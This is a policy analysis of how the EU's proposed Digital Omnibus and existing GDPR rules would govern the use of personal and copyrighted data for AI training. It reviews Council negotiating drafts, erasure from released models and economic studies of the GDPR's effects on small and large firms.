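The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. Its new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. In return, people would have gained an unconditional right to object, whereas they now have to give reasons relating to their own situation. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes this as a bargain between developers and the people whose data they use.

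The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has since changed its position several times.

| Date | Text | Legitimate interest for AI training | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | Separate article | Unconditional |
| April 2026 | Council draft | No separate article | Existing rule |
| May 2026 | Council draft | Explanatory recital only | Existing rule |
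| October 2026 | Council negotiating position | Separate article again | Existing rule, restated |

In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the new article provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). But the Council's April draft dropped it. The reasons for dropping it were less restrictive than Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, suggests.

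Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, set out the objections to the proposed article on legitimate interest in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). The article would add nothing, because authorities had already confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interest. It would also single out one technology in a law meant to apply to all of them, and might suggest that one legal basis ranked above the others. An unconditional right to object might also be technically difficult to apply to AI models.

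Industry's lawyers objected to the deletion. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the German law firm Noerr argued that leaving the matter to a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, would discourage investment in European AI.

Ireland took over the presidency in July and brought the article back as Article 88bis. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real people's data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule for one technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the GDPR. Germany pressed hardest, delaying a vote so that it could propose exempting some companies from the regulation.

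The governments agreed on a position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The privacy group noyb says Germany supported the change on AI. Both accounts may be right, because the vote covered the whole package and Germany's complaints included weak protection for trade secrets.

Commentators disagree about how much the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as preserving the existing test, in which a developer's interest has to outweigh those of the people concerned. noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*, argues that it would make processing data for AI almost automatically lawful. If Cornelißen is right, a regulator could still make safeguards a condition of training. A recital in the Council of the EU's February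 draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), listed some safeguards that count in a developer's favour, including using state-of-the-art privacy techniques and respecting opt-out signals for AI training. If noyb is right, developers would have little reason to adopt these safeguards.

If people lost the unconditional right to object, developers would probably gain little training text. Suppose text is scarce and spread evenly across people. If 1% of them objected, the largest compute-optimal run would shrink by about 2%, and developers whose training compute grew fivefold a year would reach that limit about five days earlier. If 20% objected, they would reach it about three months earlier. Developers would find it much harder to locate each person's data and remove it from models already trained on it than to do without the text.

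The drafts also contain an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in training data by accident. Developers would have to delete this data when they found it, but the February draft allowed them to block it from the model's output instead if removal would take disproportionate effort, notably if it required re-engineering the model. Cornelißen describes a similar fallback in the October text for cases where deletion is technically impossible.

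An exception based on disproportionate effort would make this duty lighter for larger models, because a developer could more easily argue that retraining was disproportionate for a $700 million model than for a $1 million one. Legislators would then excuse the largest developers from the part of the duty that would burden them most.

The treatment of pseudonymised data could matter even more. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, and the Council refused. But according to Cornelißen, the Council's position would still treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind it. A developer could then buy such data and train on it outside the GDPR. This would help developers less with scraped web pages, because searching for a distinctive sentence can often reveal who wrote it.

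None of these drafts changes the minimisation duty, so regulators would still have to decide how much personal data is "necessary". But the negotiations show that legislators are willing to trade strict data protection for economic goals. If a strict duty became very expensive at the frontier, it would probably come under more pressure, because the companies paying most would have the strongest reason to lobby against it. That makes data protection law an unreliable way to slow the largest training runs over several years.

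The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about whether to compromise on data protection to help European technology companies. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says that she accepts no compromises on data protection. Stroebele Romero reports that they have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and expect Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that, and the current GDPR remains in force until they agree on one.

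## Which developers can comply

No kind of developer can fully meet all four limits on training data. Platforms are best placed for private training, and any rich company can buy licences. Small and public developers lose least by using only openly licensed text. Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, give up most of their ability to erase anything later.

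| Developer | Minimisation | Private training | Copyright | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms with their own user data | Can limit what they take from each account, but have little reason to | Possible for users' data, not for the web crawl | Can use their users' posts and buy licences | Can replace, edit or filter their models |
| Frontier developers without a large platform | Hard, because most personal data arrives in the web crawl | Possible for their customers' data only | Can buy licences | Can replace, edit or filter their models |
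| Start-ups | Easiest if the purpose is narrow | Practical in fine-tuning only | Can respect opt-outs, but can afford few licences | Can retrain what they fine-tuned, but not the base model |
| Open-weight developers | Possible before release | The guarantee survives release, but the model is weak | Depends on their funds | Only in future versions |
| Public consortia | Partly, by masking identifiers | Hard without user accounts | Can use open text and respect opt-outs | Only in future versions, if they publish the parameters |

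Some developers belong to more than one group. Google runs large platforms but also publishes some of its models, including VaultGemma.

### Private training and user accounts

Private training works better with data from more people, and protecting each person requires knowing which text is theirs. A platform with a billion accounts has enough people and knows which text belongs to each account. A start-up with a million users has too few people to pretrain a good private model, and a frontier developer that crawls the web cannot tell who wrote each page.

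A well-funded start-up could pay for the large batches that private training needs. At the price assumed earlier for the largest known run, VaultGemma's compute would cost about $450,000, which would remain affordable even if the method's overheads raised the bill. But VaultGemma is only about as useful as GPT-2.

A start-up can instead privately fine-tune another company's base model, but it then depends on how its supplier handled the pretraining data.

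User accounts also make it easier to respect people's objections to training. Meta notified European users in its apps or by email before it began training on their public posts, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. A developer that crawls the web has no way to contact most of the people whose data it collects. Meta's advantage is smaller once training has begun. The consumer group that tried to stop the training argued that data is hard to retrieve from a model, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports.

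The Cologne court accepted legitimate interest for data from Meta's own services, which the law firm Freshfields (2025) calls first-party data. The ruling therefore gives less reassurance to a competitor that scrapes similar posts from outside. The consumer group also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms. The court found no breach of that law either on a preliminary review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*.

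### Licences and free text

Licences require cash or something else the seller wants. A platform, for example, may be able to offer a publisher traffic or advertising. The cheapest of the eight deals with a reported price costs about $3 million a year. A compute-optimal training run on 2 trillion tokens would use about $1.7 million of compute at the same assumed compute price. Frontier developers can easily pay such licence fees.

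Start-ups in Europe rely heavily on the EU exception for text and data mining. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered whether the exception covers language models. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) found that training involves copying, but that it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rights holders. If the Court agreed that the exception applies, small developers could keep using most of the web without paying. But the opinion does not bind the Court, which may not rule on the question because Szpunar considered it hypothetical in this case.

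Openly licensed text is free for everyone, but it covers a larger share of the training data that developers with small budgets need. The largest open collection described earlier has 2 trillion tokens, enough for a whole training run by a developer with $1.7 million to spend on compute. The largest known run needs about 41 trillion. A law that allowed only open text would therefore leave frontier developers short of data long before it left start-ups short. The results for the Comma dataset suggest that such a law would still lower the quality of small models.

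### Erasure after release

An open-weight developer can replace, edit or filter only the copies of a model that it runs itself. People who downloaded the old version can keep using it without a filter. Even if they switch to an edited version, compressing it may bring back the deleted text.

Article 17(2) of the GDPR partly addresses this problem. A controller that has made personal data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers processing the data about the erasure request. If a regulator decided that a published model contained personal data, the developer might have to announce erasure requests to the model's users, but it would have no technical means of making them act on those requests.

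Open-weight developers therefore need to do most of their compliance work before release. Redaction, opt-outs and private training shape the parameters, so their effects carry over to every copy. This work also matters more for these developers because attackers with full access to the parameters can extract training data more easily, as Google's *VaultGemma* warns.

The Swiss consortium behind Apertus did much of its compliance work at this stage. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searched the training text for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. These searches don't catch names. The team also left mathematics and code unmasked, because the software mistook too many harmless strings in them for personal data.

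The consortium published its data scripts, training code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models, so outsiders can check its compliance in ways they cannot check a closed developer's. But if someone later asks for their data to be erased, traces of it may remain in several public versions of the model.

### Did the GDPR help large firms?

Many economists have studied whether the GDPR strengthened large companies at the expense of small ones. Johnson (2024) reviews this work in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, finds that most of it documents harm to firms, and concludes that smaller firms suffered more. Three of the main studies cover website suppliers, mobile apps and cloud computing.

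Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. To measure concentration, they squared each vendor's percentage market share and added the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The table shows changes compared with before the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

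| Measure | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all services | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, all services | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors and kept large ones. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among the rest, which suggests that the law was responsible. A study of more than 110,000 websites by Peukert and colleagues, summarised by PYMNTS, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it.

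However, the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw little risk. Johnson and colleagues also had no clean control group, and vendor use had been growing before the law, so they trusted the first-week results more. The overall concentration score peaked at only 171 out of 10,000.

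*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so the missing new apps mattered more. Apps launched after the law attracted 45% less total usage than earlier groups, relative to the size of the market, which suggests that the law kept out future successes as well as failures.

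In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) dispute the cause, pointing out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters that followed, and it had lost nearly as many beforehand.

Comparing countries does not show whether the GDPR caused apps to leave the Play Store. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

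Google's clean-up probably explains much of the exit but less of the fall in new apps, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the effect was real but smaller than the headline figures.

The study of cloud computing has the best control group. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US firms, using a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than the US firms. The paper estimates that data would have to become 22% more expensive on average to produce this change. The estimated increase is 29%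 for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

Total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%, because most firms spend little on data. The estimate leaves out fixed costs such as legal advice, which probably burden small firms most. It also assumes that, without the law, EU and US firms in the same industry would have changed similarly.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, raises broader objections in its discussion paper *GDPR* (2025). It warns against applying results from online advertising to the whole economy, and argues that compliance cannot be very expensive in a country where enforcement is weak. The website study casts doubt on the second objection. About three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, before anyone in the industry had paid a fine, so firms evidently spend money to avoid penalties they may never face. CNIL does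 accept that large companies find it easier to comply.

### What carries over to model training

The website study is mainly about how customers choose suppliers. Businesses choosing a language model might similarly favor large suppliers, because these may seem more likely to survive a lawsuit. That would affect who can sell models more than who can train them.

App developers most resemble the many small companies that fine-tune models for particular uses. If one in eleven of these companies chose not to launch a product, customers would lose some choice, but frontier models would hardly change. The price of compute is already a much higher barrier for the few companies that train those models.

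The cloud study is closer to model training because it measures data and computation together. It found that firms cannot easily replace one with the other, much as a developer that runs short of text gains little from adding parameters. The most relevant cost figure is probably the 5.3% rise in software firms' combined spending on data and computation, which would be equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.05. However, the study excluded multinational companies, which include the largest AI developers, and it measured the storage of business data rather than the use of scraped text.

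Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The smaller sum would add 85% to the cost of a $2 million training run, while the larger would add 10% to the cost of a $700 million run. The surveys cover whole businesses, so they only roughly indicate the burden on a developer, but they fit the expectation that fixed costs hurt small developers most.

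The three studies provide little evidence on the other limits. None of them covered copyright opt-outs or removing data from a trained model, and all their data predates ChatGPT. According to CNIL, research on AI patents suggests that the GDPR's net effect on innovation may be statistically insignificant, and that the law shifted inventors towards techniques that protect privacy.

European rules might even give local developers some advantage. Euronews (2026) reports that a Center for the Governance of AI study of 375 language models found that 11% of advanced releases were late or unavailable in Europe compared with the US. A compliant European developer would face less competition while those models are unavailable. But European start-ups that build on those models would have to wait for them.

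### Help for smaller developers

Legislators can offset some of these disadvantages with lighter duties. The AI Act already lets small companies list fewer of the domains they scraped in their public summaries. CNIL raises the possibility of an "asymmetric" approach to the GDPR, in which regulators would treat large and small companies differently. But a small company's model can reveal someone's address just as a large company's can, so reducing paperwork would harm the public less than exempting start-ups from minimisation or erasure.

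The GDPR's maximum fine is 4% of annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined twice its turnover. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate and would rarely fine a company that much, but a cautious investor may still worry about the maximum.

The Digital Omnibus's changes for AI training apply to developers of every size, so they are a poor substitute for lighter duties aimed at small firms. noyb calls the changes "massive loopholes". Platforms might benefit most, since they hold the most personal data.

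Shared datasets help more directly, because one team does work that every developer would otherwise repeat. For example, anyone can use the Common Pile without repeating its researchers' licence checks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published tools for removing sites that opted out, so a start-up doesn't have to collect the robots.txt files itself. But someone has to keep the lists of opted-out sites current, and a developer remains responsible for mistakes in a dataset it downloads.

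Public computing centres can pay for the training itself. Apertus used up to 4,096 chips on Alps, a Swiss research supercomputer. At the price assumed earlier, training its larger model would have cost about $9 million, which few start-ups or universities could afford. Matching the largest known training run would take about 80 times as much compute, so a centre of this size can support useful compliant models but not frontier ones.

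Shared text and public compute don't give a small developer a billion users or the money for licences. A royalty like the one proposed in India would ease the licensing problem. For private training, large companies can help most practically by publishing their privately trained models. A start-up can already download VaultGemma and privately fine-tune it on its own customers' data, with a formal privacy guarantee for both the original training and the fine-tuning.
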